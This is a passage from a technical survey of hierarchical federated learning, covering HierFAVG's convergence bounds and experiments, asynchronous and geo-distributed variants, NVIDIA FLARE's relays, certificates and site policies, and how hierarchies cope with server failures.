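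The group server averages out differences within a group every $\kappa_1$ steps, but differences between groups build up for all $\kappa_1\kappa_2$ steps until the root server averages them. The $\Delta$ part of the bound therefore grows exponentially with $\kappa_2$, and the $\delta$ part only with its square. For example, with $\kappa_1 = 6$ and $\eta\beta = 0.1$, raising $\kappa_2$ from 1 to 10 multiplies the $\delta$ part by 109 and the $\Delta$ part by about 1,700. If every group has the same mix of data, $\Delta$ is zero and averaging rarely at the root does little harm.

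This neat contrast holds only for convex losses. Liu and colleagues also proved a bound for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, and there both parts grow exponentially with $\kappa_2$. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Why Local Aggregation Helps*, replaced it with a much tighter one that also covers training on random batches of data. In their bound, the cost of uneven data is proportional to

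$$(\kappa_1\kappa_2)^2\,\Delta^2 + \kappa_1^2\,\delta^2$$

if $\Delta^2$ and $\delta^2$ now stand for average squared differences. With $\kappa_1 = 6$ and $\kappa_2 = 10$, differences between groups count 3,600 times and differences within groups 36 times.

Wang and colleagues also showed that the differences between groups and within groups add up to a fixed total, so regrouping the clients only changes how that total is split. In the four-client example, the clients' optima lie at an average squared distance of 26 from the overall mean of 6. With the original groups, 25 of this is between groups and 1 is within them, while with the mixed groups all 26 is within them.

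Random grouping does fairly well by this measure. If $n$ clients are split at random into $N$ equal groups, the between-group share of the total is on average at most $(N-1)/(n-1)$. For 50 clients in 5 groups, this bound is 4/49, or about 8 per cent. The combined factor is then about 327, compared with 36 if the root server averaged everyone every 6 steps and 3,600 if it did so every 60 steps. In the worst case, hierarchical averaging does better than a central server that averages rarely and worse than one that averages often, which Wang and colleagues call the "sandwich behavior".

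Grouping clients by their data could work better than grouping them at random, but whoever assigns the groups must know something about each client's data, which federated learning is supposed to keep private. Grouping by location doesn't require this knowledge, but it tends to put similar clients together, which raises $\Delta$.

Differences between groups also affect how well the finished model works on new data. Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026), in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, treat groups, clients and examples as random draws, each from the level above, and find that the top levels matter most. Their simplest model averages all the data. With 5 groups of 10 clients, this divides the variance between groups by 5, the number of groups, and the variance between clients in the same group by 50, the total number of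 clients. Adding clients to the same five groups does not reduce the contribution from differences between groups.

### Simulated time and energy

Liu and colleagues tested HierFAVG in a simulation with 50 clients and 5 group servers. Each group had 10 clients with equal amounts of data. They assumed that an exchange with the root server took ten times as long as one with a group server.

For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each client held images of a single digit. The ten clients in each group covered all ten digits when groups were evenly mixed, but only five when they were uneven. The table gives the simulated seconds until the model classified 85 per cent of test images correctly. In every row, clients take 60 training steps between root averages.

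| $\kappa_1$ | $\kappa_2$ | Evenly mixed groups | Uneven groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 385.9 | 405.5 |
| 30 | 2 | 251.1 | 312.4 |
| 15 | 4 | 177.3 | 218.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 97.7 | 148.4 |

The saving comes entirely from needing fewer cycles. Under the assumed delays, a cycle from one root average to the next takes 2.8 seconds in the top row and 3.9 seconds in the bottom row, because of the extra group exchanges. The totals imply that evenly mixed groups needed 138 root averages in the top row and 25 in the bottom row, while uneven groups needed 145 and 38.

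Liu and colleagues also kept $\kappa_1$ at 60 and raised $\kappa_2$, so that clients contacted the root server less often. With evenly mixed groups, accuracy rose almost exactly as before. With uneven groups, learning slowed, as the theory predicts.

The test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, used a model with 5.9 million parameters, about 270 times as many as the MNIST model. Each client held two of the ten classes and joined a group at random. Clients took 50 steps between root averages, and the target accuracy was 70 per cent.

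| $\kappa_1$ | $\kappa_2$ | Time (seconds) | Energy used by devices (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 109,800 | 7,117.5 |
| 25 | 2 | 75,760 | 6,731 |
| 10 | 5 | 65,330 | 9,635 |
| 5 | 10 | 49,350 | 13,135 |

The fastest setting cut the time from about 30 hours to 14 but raised energy use by 85 per cent. A device used 16.5 joules to send the model to the group server and only 0.4 for a training step. The two figures in the bottom row do not quite agree, since 13,135 joules corresponds to 71 root averages, which would take about 61,000 seconds under the assumed delays. One of the figures is probably wrong, but this setting would still be the fastest and use the most energy. Whoever sets $\kappa_2$ therefore chooses between saving the operator's time and saving the clients' batteries.

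### Adding group averages or replacing root averages

A test on real devices seems at first to contradict these results. *EdgeFaaS* (2026) describes a system for running programs across small devices, nearby servers and the cloud. In one trial, the system trained a digit classifier on 100 Raspberry Pi computers. Centralised training was the slowest arrangement but reached 84.74 per cent accuracy, while ten groups of ten devices trained fastest and reached only 70.96 per cent.

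Liu and colleagues kept the spacing of root averages fixed and added group averages in between, while the *EdgeFaaS* trial replaced most of the global averages with group averages. Every device in that trial took 2,500 training steps, with an average after every 100. The central server averaged all 100 devices 25 times, but in the hierarchical arrangements the root server combined the group servers' averages only 5 times. Both results agree with the sandwich that Wang and colleagues described. Even so, a loss of almost 14 points would be surprising if every group had held the same mix of digits.

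Zhou, Li and Lyu (2026), in *Unified Analyses for Hierarchical Federated Learning*, conclude that a hierarchy is valuable for handling large numbers of clients, and that a well-chosen single layer may learn faster. They compared averaging with a ring, in which one participant trains the model and hands it to the next. Each method can be used within groups, between groups or at both levels, which gives four layouts. With 100 clients in 10 groups, averaging at both levels, as in HierFAVG, gave the lowest accuracy in nearly every test. On CIFAR-10 with all data evenly mixed, it reached 88.48 per cent, against 91.53 per cent for rings at both levels. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to averaging twice, which shrinks the effective size of each learning step.

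Zhou and colleagues' charts measure training in global rounds, which favours rings because in one round of a double ring the model passes through all 100 clients in turn, while averaging lets them train at the same time. They argue that rings can still be competitive on slow networks, because parallel clients compete for bandwidth and wait for the slowest. A ring also changes who controls the result, since no root server combines the groups and each group server receives its predecessor's model. A single client with unusual data can disrupt training along the whole chain.

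Zhou and colleagues also state that differences between groups do more damage than differences within them in all four layouts. Their measurements support this less clearly for averaging at both levels:

| Dataset | Everything mixed | Only clients within groups differ | Only groups differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.48% | 87.01% | 87.03% |
| CINIC-10 | 76.88% | 74.25% | 74.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.70% | 87.45% | 88.21% |

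Differences between groups and differences within groups lower accuracy by about the same amount here, though on Fashion-MNIST differences within groups lower it more. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a large effect, a fall of 6 points on CINIC-10 when groups differ, but they measured it in a layout with rings inside the groups. The theory describes a worst case that grows as contact with the root becomes less frequent, and an ordinary training run may do much better.

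### Reducing drift between root averages

Instead of contacting the root server more often, a system can correct each client's direction of travel. Fang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Multi-Timescale Gradient Correction*, add two terms to every local step:

$$x \leftarrow x - \gamma\,\big(\nabla F_i(x) + z_i + y_j\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The term $z_i$ estimates the difference between the group's gradient and the client's, and the client updates it after each group average. The term $y_j$ estimates the difference between the overall gradient and the group's, and the group server updates it after each root average.

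In the four-client example, the client whose optimum is 0 has a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, so its gradient is $x$. Its group's gradient is $x - 1$ and the overall gradient is $x - 6$, which gives $z_i = -1$ and $y_j = -5$. With these corrections and a learning rate of one half, the client steps halfway towards 6 instead of 0. The other three clients do the same, and both groups approach 6 between root averages. In a real network the corrections go out of date as the model changes, but Fang and colleagues still proved a bound that does not worsen as the data become more uneven. The method needs little extra communication because it estimates the corrections from models that clients and servers already exchange. The method also gives the servers more influence over local training, since a client adds $y_j$ to every step and cannot calculate it from its own data.

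Another remedy uses clients within range of several group servers. *Hybrid Hierarchical Federated Learning over 5G/NextG Wireless Networking* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lets such a client average the models of all the group servers it can reach, train the result and send it back to each of them. In a simulation where two of the ten classes dominated each group, 15 such clients out of 57 made training up to twice as fast. *FedOC* (2025) also passes models between groups through clients in overlapping areas. On MNIST, its training converged in fewer than 250 rounds without any averaging at the root server, so clients can sometimes take over the root server's role of spreading what each group has learned. The drawback of the hybrid design is that two or more group servers receive the same client's model.

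### Letting group servers set the timetable

HierFAVG makes every group wait for the slowest one. *HiFlash* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) keeps the waiting within groups, where links are fast, but removes it between them. When a group server is ready, it requests the latest global model, runs its group rounds and sends back the result, which the root server merges immediately. As in Meta's asynchronous mode, the root server gives less weight to results that started from an older version of the model. A learned controller adjusts how out of date a group's model may be. With very uneven data, HiFlash used 42 per cent less communication than HierFAVG.

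In *GeoFL* (2025), Gan, Li and colleagues first measured the links that Liu and colleagues had to assume. Bandwidth between Amazon data centres in ten regions was scarce and varied widely. In their test layout, a group server's exchange with the root server in Frankfurt took a median of 3.2 seconds, 6.4 times the 0.5 seconds for a client's exchange with its group server, so the assumed factor of ten was somewhat high but reasonable. An exchange took 5 seconds over the link to São Paulo and 0.58 seconds over the link to Paris, so a single timetable for all groups wastes a great deal of time.

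GeoFL therefore lets each group server decide when to report. After every group round, the server calculates how much its model has changed from the global model in size and direction. It reports once the change passes a threshold, or after five rounds at the latest. The threshold falls as training goes on, and falls faster for groups with good connections. The root server still decides how many clients each group contributes, in proportion to the group's population.

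The researchers emulated this system on 32 GPUs, with group servers in Ireland, Virginia and Mumbai. The table shows the hours until accuracy levelled off, with the final accuracy in brackets. The middle column is for a version of HierFAVG in which the root server merges each group's model as soon as it arrives.

| Task | HierFAVG | HierFAVG, merging on arrival | GeoFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2.11 (67.55%) | 0.66 (66.90%) | 0.28 (69.11%) |
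| Spoken commands | 10.20 (65.00%) | 4.00 (63.86%) | 2.10 (65.45%) |
| Landmarks | 13.35 (42.83%) | 6.12 (41.38%) | 3.50 (43.20%) |
| Human activity | 10.06 (69.24%) | 3.06 (66.87%) | 2.16 (69.40%) |

Merging on arrival produced much of the speed-up but lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 points. GeoFL recovered the loss, partly because its group servers compare their clients' models and adjust each one's influence according to how closely it resembles the others. This requires a group server to read every client's model, which secure aggregation would prevent.

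The same structure has spread to the training of language models, where the aim is to combine distant computing sites and privacy plays no part. Kim, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HALoS*, simulated 16 workers in four regions, each worker being a set of processors with its own copy of the model. A regional server applies its workers' updates as they arrive and reports to the global server after a set number of them. It keeps training while it waits for a reply, and then blends the global model $\Theta$ into its own model $\theta$:

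$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\,\Theta$$

HierFAVG corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, where the global model replaces the group's model. The best value in the tests was 0.25. With that value, group A in the four-client example would continue from 1.69 after the root average instead of from 4.5. A group server that could set its own $\alpha$ would decide how closely its clients follow the rest of the system.

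HALoS reached the same loss up to 7.5 times faster than DiLoCo, a method in which all workers synchronise directly and wait for the slowest. It was sensitive to group size, and training diverged when the regions had 2, 4, 4 and 6 workers and one server each. Kim and colleagues fixed this by giving every server two workers, so that some regions had several servers. The global server can also use momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one. In a test with uneven data, where each worker held the lines of different Shakespeare characters, this lowered accuracy from 50.0 to 46.9 per cent.

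| Design | When a group reports | How the root server merges | What happens to the group's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HierFAVG | On one timetable for all groups | Waits for every group | The global model replaces it |
| HiFlash | When its group rounds are done | On arrival, with less weight for old versions | The global model replaces it |
| GeoFL | When the group server finds enough change, or after five rounds | On arrival, with less weight for groups long out of contact | The global model replaces it |
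| HALoS | After a set number of worker updates | On arrival | The group server keeps part of it |

Azimi-Abarghouyi, Bennis and Tassiulas (2026), in *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Networked AI*, argue that designers should go further and give each layer work that suits the information it has, how well it is connected and how much others trust it. They recommend matching the learning layers to a network's existing control layers, since an extra layer without a counterpart only adds delay and complexity.

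### Trust that the algorithm takes for granted

Liu and colleagues assume that every client and server follows HierFAVG and always responds, so they do not model attacks or server failures. Because averaging is synchronous, a missing client would hold up its group and a missing group would hold up everyone, and the algorithm has no rule for either case.

Each group server receives its clients' models unmasked, while the root server receives only the groups' averages. The settings that made training fastest also reveal the most to the group server. With $\kappa_1 = 6$ and $\kappa_2 = 10$, it receives ten models from each client per root average, instead of the one it would receive with $\kappa_1 = 60$. Each of the ten reflects only six training steps, so it is closer to the single-batch gradients from which attackers can reconstruct images.

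A group server that reports a false average shifts the global model in proportion to its group's share of the data. Gan and colleagues assigned each location in a worldwide collection of landmark photographs to the nearest of ten sites. Frankfurt received more than half of the locations, and Seoul and Tokyo together received less than 1 per cent. If the training examples were distributed the same way, HierFAVG would give the Frankfurt group server's average more than half of the weight in the global model.

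## NVIDIA FLARE: message relays, certificates and site rules between organisations

NVIDIA FLARE is open-source software for federated learning between organisations such as hospitals and banks. Google owned every server in its phone-training system, but a FLARE project usually has several owners. They have to decide who vouches for a new participant and whether a hospital must run a program written by a researcher elsewhere.

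A federated learning project can be hierarchical in three ways: messages can travel through a tree of machines, servers can combine updates in stages, and some people can have authority over others. In HierFAVG, group servers both carry their clients' messages and combine their updates. FLARE lets a project separately arrange how messages travel and how updates are combined, and it handles authority separately from both.

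Suppose a national health institute runs the root server. Two regional authorities each run a relay (R1 and R2) and an aggregating node (N for the north, S for the south), and each region has three hospitals.

```
How messages travel               Where updates are combined

          server                            server
         /      \                          /      \
       R1        R2                       N        S
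    / |  |  \  / |  |  \                / | \    / | \
   N N1 N2 N3 S S1 S2 S3              N1 N2 N3  S1 S2 S3
```

### Relays carry messages

In a basic project, every client connects directly to the server. NVIDIA's *Hierarchical Communication and Clients* recommends relays for larger projects, particularly those with more than 1,000 clients. A relay connects to the server or another relay above it and accepts connections from the nodes below it. Relays can form a tree of any depth, and clients can attach at any point.

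NVIDIA advises keeping fewer than 100 children under each parent, although the software sets no such limit. With 99 children per parent, one layer of relays is enough for 9,801 clients and two layers for about 970,000.

Each node's name gives its path from the server, excluding the server itself. Hospital N1 is `R1.N1`. If the north added a second relay, R11, below the first and moved the hospital there, the hospital's name would become `R1.R11.N1`. Any node can send messages to any other, so N1 can reach S1 although they share no relay.

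A FLARE relay only forwards traffic, unlike the group servers that some designs call "relays". It reduces the number of connections to the server but not the amount of data the server must process. If 1,000 hospitals sit behind 20 relays and each hospital sends a 100-megabyte update, the server has 20 connections but still receives 100 gigabytes per round.

By default, FLARE uses mutual TLS, in which the machines at both ends of a connection prove their identity and encrypt what passes between them. A relay is one end of each of its connections, so it can read a message unless the sender has also encrypted it for the final recipient. NVIDIA's *FLARE Architecture* lists end-to-end encryption among the software's capabilities, but NVIDIA's *CellNet Architecture* states only that messages "can be encrypted". A project with relays under separate ownership should therefore check that end-to-end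 encryption is on. It should also avoid copying the connection settings from NVIDIA's sample project file, which turns encryption off. This is harmless on the single machine NVIDIA wrote the sample for, but not between hospitals.

### Parent clients combine updates

The project file can name one client as the parent of another. The parent can then average its children's updates and pass on the result. This makes it a group server, although NVIDIA still calls it a client. Hospital N1 is also called `N.N1` in this tree. If N and S each send one average, the server processes two updates per round instead of six.

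A child usually has no direct connection to its parent, so N1's update goes up to R1 and back down to N. If N were attached to R2 instead, the update would pass through R1, the server and R2. NVIDIA recommends matching the two trees to avoid these extra steps. Matching them also keeps northern updates away from machines that don't need to handle them.

NVIDIA's *Hierarchical FLARE* applies the same structure to phones and other devices. The lowest clients average updates from devices, each higher client averages the results from below, and the server produces the final average. Devices connect through "web nodes", which only forward messages and use each device's ID number to connect it to the same client every time. In one sample tree of 25 sites, the server and 18 clients can aggregate, while the 6 relays only forward traffic.

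Aggregation can also take place away from the server, depending on the algorithm. According to NVIDIA's *Security FAQ*, federated averaging takes place on the server, but in swarm learning a randomly chosen site aggregates each round. The final model then stays at that site.

The AIoTwin research project, which Vuknić describes, combines forwarding and aggregation in one node. It extends Flower, another open-source framework for federated learning. The group server, which AIoTwin calls a "local aggregator", runs a Flower client and a Flower server as two threads of one program:

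1. The client thread receives the global model and places it in shared memory.
2. The server thread trains the model with its own clients for a set number of local rounds and merges their updates.
3. The client thread sends the merged model to the root server.

The root server is a standard Flower server that treats each group server as an ordinary client. One AIoTwin node therefore does the work of both R1 and N, so an operator cannot assign forwarding to one organisation and aggregation to another without redesigning the node.

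Vuknić lists several ways of choosing which machines aggregate, including computing power, network delay and similarity of data. More advanced systems let machines switch roles during training. Although these criteria are technical, making the machine with the most memory an aggregator in a hospital network would also let its owner read its neighbours' updates.

### Who issues the certificates

The right to admit participants or approve jobs in FLARE depends on certificates and policies, not on position in either tree. Each project has one Project Admin, who enrols the participants and, according to NVIDIA's *Terminologies and Roles*, also manages the server. The Project Admin creates the root certificate authority, whose key signs the certificates of all servers, relays, clients and users. A user's certificate states their name, organisation and role, and each site uses these details to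 decide what the user may do.

Under the original procedure, which remains available, the Project Admin's software also generates everyone's private keys. The Project Admin sends them out in password-protected startup kits, so someone who obtained the kits and passwords could pose as any participant. NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* describes an alternative that arrived in version 2.8:

1. A hospital creates its own private key and sends the Project Admin a certificate request that does not contain the key.
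2. The Project Admin signs the request and returns it with the root certificate and the server's approved address.
3. The Project Admin sends the root certificate's fingerprint, a short code calculated from it, through a separate trusted channel.
4. The hospital checks the fingerprint and builds its own startup kit.

Checking the fingerprint protects the hospital if an attacker intercepts the reply and substitutes a different root certificate. The check is optional, and a hospital that skips it still gets a working kit.

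The Project Admin no longer sees the private keys but still decides whose certificates are valid. A dishonest Project Admin could sign a second certificate in a hospital's name, or one that describes an outsider as hospital staff. Rules based on certificates would then admit the impostor.

The alternative procedure also does not directly support enclaves or homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up encrypted updates without reading them. Both need matching settings at every site, and NVIDIA directs projects that use them to the original procedure. A hospital that wants to hide its update from the server must therefore let the person who manages that server create the hospital's private key.

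A thief who had the root key could create valid identities for every part of the project. The key therefore seems to be a single point of compromise, although NVIDIA claims in its security overview for version 2.8.1 that local control "ensures that no single point of compromise can affect the entire system". A site can reduce this risk by adding its own login system as a second check. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* acknowledges that malicious administrators remain a risk whatever the organisations have agreed.

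### Who may start or stop a job

NVIDIA's *Identity Security*, written for version 2.5, describes three roles besides the Project Admin. An Org Admin manages one organisation's sites, a lead researcher runs studies, and a member researcher normally only observes them. Since version 2.8, one installation can host several studies, and a person can be a lead researcher in one and a member researcher in another.

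Before version 2.2.1, the server enforced a single policy for everyone. Each organisation now writes and enforces its own, and the server cannot override it. When a researcher submits a job, the server checks only its own policy. Before the job runs, the server checks again and every client involved checks its own policy. If the job contains the researcher's own code, they also check whether the researcher may bring custom code. This check is important because the code will run beside the organisation's data.

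In NVIDIA's sample policy, a site accepts jobs from any lead researcher but custom code only from its own staff. If all six hospitals adopt this policy and a lead researcher at N1 submits a job with custom code, the other five will refuse it. Such refusals can prevent a job from running even after the server has accepted it. The sample also lets the Project Admin do anything on the site, which a cautious hospital might want to change.

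Hospitals have less say over a job once the server has accepted it. The commands for managing jobs, such as aborting them, deleting them or downloading their results, run only on the server. A hospital can write rules about these commands in its own policy, but NVIDIA warns that such rules have no effect. The hospital can shut down its own client, but its policy cannot stop someone from aborting the whole job or downloading the finished model.

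A hospital has firmer control over what leaves its machines. It can limit the computing power that jobs use, block remote commands and filter outgoing updates. A filter might remove certain parameters or add noise for differential privacy, and it applies whatever the job's settings are. According to NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management*, the Org Admin can also install filters written by the site. None of these rules controls what N or the server does with an update after it arrives. Adding noise also reduces accuracy, and hospitals that each add their own need more noise in total than a trusted N would.

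An earlier FLARE design, the *Hierarchy Unification Bridge*, gave the regions more authority, but NVIDIA deprecated it in version 2.7. Each region had a complete FLARE system with its own server, users and certificates. The regional system acted as a client of the national one, much as AIoTwin's group server does. A national user could submit or abort a job for every level, but could not inspect the regional systems through the national one. A regional user could submit or abort jobs only for that region and any levels below it.

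This autonomy made the system harder to run. Each regional server scheduled national jobs itself, and a delay in scheduling could make the national system abort the job. The software also had to rewrite each job for the lower level, so regional servers could no longer verify its original signature. In the current design, one root authority and one server cover the whole tree, and a region has only the rights of an ordinary site.

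### Losing the server or a regional node

Up to version 2.0, the server was a single point of failure. NVIDIA's *High Availability and Server Failover* explains that version 2.1 let a project keep standby servers, and a program called the Overseer selected the active one. The servers saved the state of running jobs in shared storage, so a standby could automatically take over and continue them.

The current version no longer has this feature. NVIDIA's *System Architecture* for version 2.6 still included the Overseer, but *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* lists its code as removed. NVIDIA's glossary still allows "one or more" servers per project, which looks left over from the old design.

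The server's operator therefore has to arrange for its recovery. NVIDIA's *Running FLARE in Kubernetes* describes a server that reads its certificates and settings from a separate storage volume. Kubernetes, a system for managing software containers, can restart a crashed server with the same identity, but this does not provide a standby server with an up-to-date record of each job. FLARE runs each job in its own process, so one job can crash without bringing down the server or the other jobs.

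The effect of losing a regional node depends on its task. If R1 fails, the northern hospitals lose contact with the server, because the project file gives each node only one upward connection. If N fails but R1 still works, the hospitals can reach the server but have nowhere to send their updates for averaging. Some research designs handle such a loss by moving clients to another group server.

### What each party can do in the national project

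The following table assumes that the project uses end-to-end encryption but not homomorphic encryption or enclaves, and that everyone uses only the access their role gives them.

| Party | Can read | Can alter | Can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital N1 | Its own data and the models it receives | Its own update | Its own part, or a job that needs it |
| Operator of relay R1 | When its hospitals send messages, and how much | No message contents | All northern traffic |
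| Operator of N | Each northern hospital's update | The northern average | The northern contribution |
| Operator of the server | The two regional averages | The global model | Every job |
| Lead researcher | The results of their own jobs | The training program, within each site's rules | Their own jobs |
| Project Admin | Whatever the server can read | The global model and the list of participants | The whole project |

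In this example the same regional authority runs both R1 and N, so encrypting messages to stop the relay from reading them hides nothing from that authority. The encryption would matter more if a telecoms company ran R1.

The Project Admin could probably go further by misusing the root key to sign a false certificate for N. An accomplice with that certificate might take N's place and receive each northern hospital's update separately, although the server normally gets only their average.

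Every hospital therefore has to trust the Project Admin, the operators of the nodes that combine its updates, and whoever guards the root key. It also has to trust the other hospitals to train honestly. A certificate proves that an update came from N2, but N2 can still train on corrupted data or overstate its number of examples.

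## Keeping training going when a root or group server fails

A FLARE project stops when its only server stops, no matter how many relays and parent clients are below it. But papers on hierarchical federated learning often present extra layers as protection against failure. For example, *A Generalized Hierarchical Federated Learning Framework with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) argues that a multi-layer hierarchy "reduces the risk of single points of failure" and keeps malicious behaviour within local groups.

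Other recent papers are more critical of the same layout. *CPFedAvg* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the root server as a bottleneck and a single point of failure. *TrustHFL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues) adds that group servers create more points that can fail, and that the effects of an attack can spread from layer to layer. *Architectural Patterns for the Design of Federated Learning Systems* (2021) had already noted that a failed group server may disconnect all of its clients, and that group servers tend to have weaker security than the central server.

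Whether a hierarchy handles failures better than a single server depends on which machine fails. Losing a group server affects only its own clients. If the root fails, the groups can keep training, but their models drift apart and global training stops. Each client also depends on two machines instead of one.

*Failure-tolerant Distributed Learning for Anomaly Detection in Wireless Networks* (2023) pointed out that much of the earlier work on crashes considered only the clients and assumed that the server would never fail.

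### How much availability a hierarchy costs

A rough calculation with illustrative figures indicates the size of the effect, assuming that every server is up 99 per cent of the time and that servers fail independently.

| What has to work | Share of the time | Hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A client reaches a central server | 99% | 88 |
| A client reaches the root through its group server | 98.01% | 174 |
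| The root and all ten group servers are up | 89.5% | 917 |
| A client reaches either of two roots through its group server | 98.99% | 88 |
| The same, with a choice of two group servers | 99.98% | 2 |

The second row is 0.99 × 0.99, and the third is 0.99 multiplied by itself eleven times. Two root servers are both down only 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, so at least one is up 99.99 per cent of the time. Multiplying that by 0.99 for the group server gives 98.99 per cent. The second root therefore raises a client's availability almost to that of a centralised system, but can't raise it further because the client still depends on one group server.

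The 89.5 per cent figure applies to designs such as HierFAVG, in which the root server waits for every group. If the root server accepted a result with one of the ten groups missing, training could proceed 98.6 per cent of the time, but the model would learn nothing from that group while it was missing.

Real failures are often not independent. Two root servers can share a data centre's power supply or run the same program with the same bugs. If half of one root server's failures also took down the other, the client's figure would be 98.5 per cent instead of 98.99, and the second root would make up only half of the loss.

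### Bringing the root back

Availability also depends on how quickly a failed server returns. A server that runs for 99 hours between crashes and takes an hour to restore is up 99 per cent of the time. Cutting the repair time to six minutes raises its availability to 99.9 per cent. If the root and the group servers all recovered that quickly, a client could reach the root 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 98.99 per cent if the only change were adding a second root.

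*Flotilla* (2025) takes this approach with a single central server. It stores the current state of the training session in a database outside the server, and a restarted server resumes from that state. Training then depends on the database, which must survive the crash.

Google's system restarts failed components on machines that one company owns. *Totoro+* also recovers from failures, but across machines with many owners, any of which can become a root server. In each round, the root copies its training state to the machines physically closest to it, two by default. If the root disappears, a server directly below it sends a message addressed to the training job's ID number. The network delivers the message to the working machine whose ID number is closest to the job's. That machine becomes the new root, collects the saved state and continues training. Clients of a failed group server find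 a new parent by sending the same kind of message.

In tests on a tree of 1,000 machines, with up to 128 random machines failing at once, recovery time rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of failures doubled. Random failures are a fairly easy test for this design, though, because all three copies sit next to the root and a local power cut could destroy them together.

The owner of the training job still sets the rules for choosing clients and combining updates, but the replacement root is selected automatically by ID number. The new root may belong to a company that the clients have never dealt with.

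### Passing one model between group servers

Another remedy is to have no root server at all. Yan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Federated Learning in Hierarchical Architecture on Non-IID Datasets*, proposed an algorithm called Fed-CHS, in which the group servers take turns to train a single model. Their aim was to reduce communication. Fed-CHS works as follows:

1. The group server that holds the model sends it to its clients.
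2. Each client computes a gradient on a random batch of its data and returns it. The group server averages the gradients and adjusts the model.
3. The group repeats this $K$ times.
4. The group server asks its neighbours how often each has held the model and how much data their clients have.
5. It passes the model to the neighbour with the fewest visits. If several are tied, it picks the one with the most data.

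Suppose group servers A, B, C and D have 100, 300, 200 and 400 examples. Every pair except A and D is connected. The model starts at A, and all visit counts start at zero. A passes the model to B, which has more data than C. B passes it to D, the largest of its three unvisited neighbours. D passes it to C, and C returns it to A, whose first turn did not count as a visit. Every group has then trained the model once, even though A and D aren't directly connected.

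Yan and colleagues simulated 100 clients in ten groups. The table shows accuracy with LeNet, a small image-recognition network. The hierarchical method in the last column also compresses its updates, which may explain part of the difference.

| Dataset | Spread of data | Fed-CHS | Centralised averaging | Hierarchical averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | More uneven | 81.98% | 73.64% | 68.05% |
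| CIFAR-10 | Less uneven | 82.37% | 80.42% | 75.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | More uneven | 47.66% | 31.51% | 35.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less uneven | 47.90% | 31.84% | 40.21% |

With a simpler network, centralised averaging was slightly ahead of Fed-CHS on handwritten digits and on the less uneven version of CIFAR-10. Fed-CHS needed less communication to reach a given accuracy, but only one group works at a time, so training may not finish sooner.

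Without a root server, the group server currently holding the model becomes the single point of failure. The holder can presumably skip an idle group server that has crashed, but if the holder itself crashes, training stops because the algorithm has no step for this case. If the holder had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing during each visit, the chance of at least one such crash over the 4,000 visits in Yan and colleagues' main tests would be about one in three.

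The previous holder could keep its copy of the model and send it to another neighbour if it gets no response, which would lose at most one visit's training. But the unresponsive server might only be slow, and then two versions of the model would be travelling through the network with no rule for merging them. Google uses a locking service to prevent the same problem with its Coordinators, but adding one would make Fed-CHS depend on one more central component.

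The server holding the model decides where to send it next by applying the visiting rule to figures that its neighbours report. Each server keeps its own visit count, so a dishonest one could leave its count at zero and keep being sent the model. Group membership stays fixed throughout training.

The last group to train has extra influence because the final model is the one it holds. In the earlier four-client example, group A's data favour a value of 1, group B's favour 11, and the best overall value is 6. If the groups take turns and each moves the model halfway to its own value, the model eventually alternates between 4.33 after A's turn and 7.67 after B's. With two such steps per turn, it alternates between 3 and 9. In Yan and colleagues' theory, too, when the groups' data differ, some error remains no matter how many rounds are run. Someone who could decide when training stops could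 therefore choose which group the model suits best.

### Several servers at the top

*CPFedAvg* replaces the root with a top layer of several servers. Each combines results from the servers below it, and the top servers occasionally mix their models with one another. In simulations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Liu, Zhou and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 18 per cent and trained up to six times faster than with earlier methods.

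Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani (2026), in *Distributed Federated Learning by Alternating Periods of Training*, studied a flatter version where every server has its own clients and exchanges models with other servers. They proved that, with suitable settings, all the servers reach a common model within a small tolerance of the ideal one.

In either design, no single server decides the final model, and the other servers can continue if one fails. But in Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani's version, each client belongs to exactly one server, so if that server fails, the client has nowhere to send its updates. Under the illustrative assumptions, this happens 1 per cent of the time, the same as in a centralised system.

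### Giving clients another way in

A client with links to several servers can survive the loss of one. In *HEAL* (2026), machines automatically become servers, called "hubs". Each client picks several hubs at random, trains the model and sends its result to all of them. A hub waits for a set period, averages whatever has arrived and sends the average to every other hub. Because a hub does not wait for any particular client or server, a missing machine means it has less data to average but does not delay it. If a client used three hubs that failed independently and each was up 99 per cent of the time, all three would be down at once only one time in a million.

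*ERIS* (2026) instead divides the model's parameters among several servers. If one server is missing, its share of the model misses that round's update and can catch up later. In tests, accuracy stayed close to normal until about half of the links between clients and servers had failed. With more failures, training became too slow to finish within the 200-round limit.

The hybrid design for mobile networks by Liu, Xue and colleagues also gives some clients several group servers, but it does so to speed up training, and it keeps the root. It would need changes to cope with a crash. To avoid counting a client twice, the design splits the client's weight equally among its group servers, so a client with 300 examples and two group servers counts as 150 examples at each. If one server fails, the client loses half its influence unless the other server raises the client's weight. In the main simulation,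 42 of the 57 clients were within range of only one group server and would have had no other to switch to if it failed.

In this design, a client's location determines which groups it belongs to, and the root server still sets the pace of training and produces the final model. In *HEAL*, each client chooses its own hubs, and the final model results from exchanges between the hubs.

### Reassigning group servers

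Group servers can also move between projects. Xiang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR-MHFL*, consider an area where several hierarchical systems operate side by side, each with its own root server. They reassign unproductive group servers by auction:

1. The scheme marks a group server as unproductive if its model improves too little or its training costs too much.
2. It sorts these servers into teams that should work well together.
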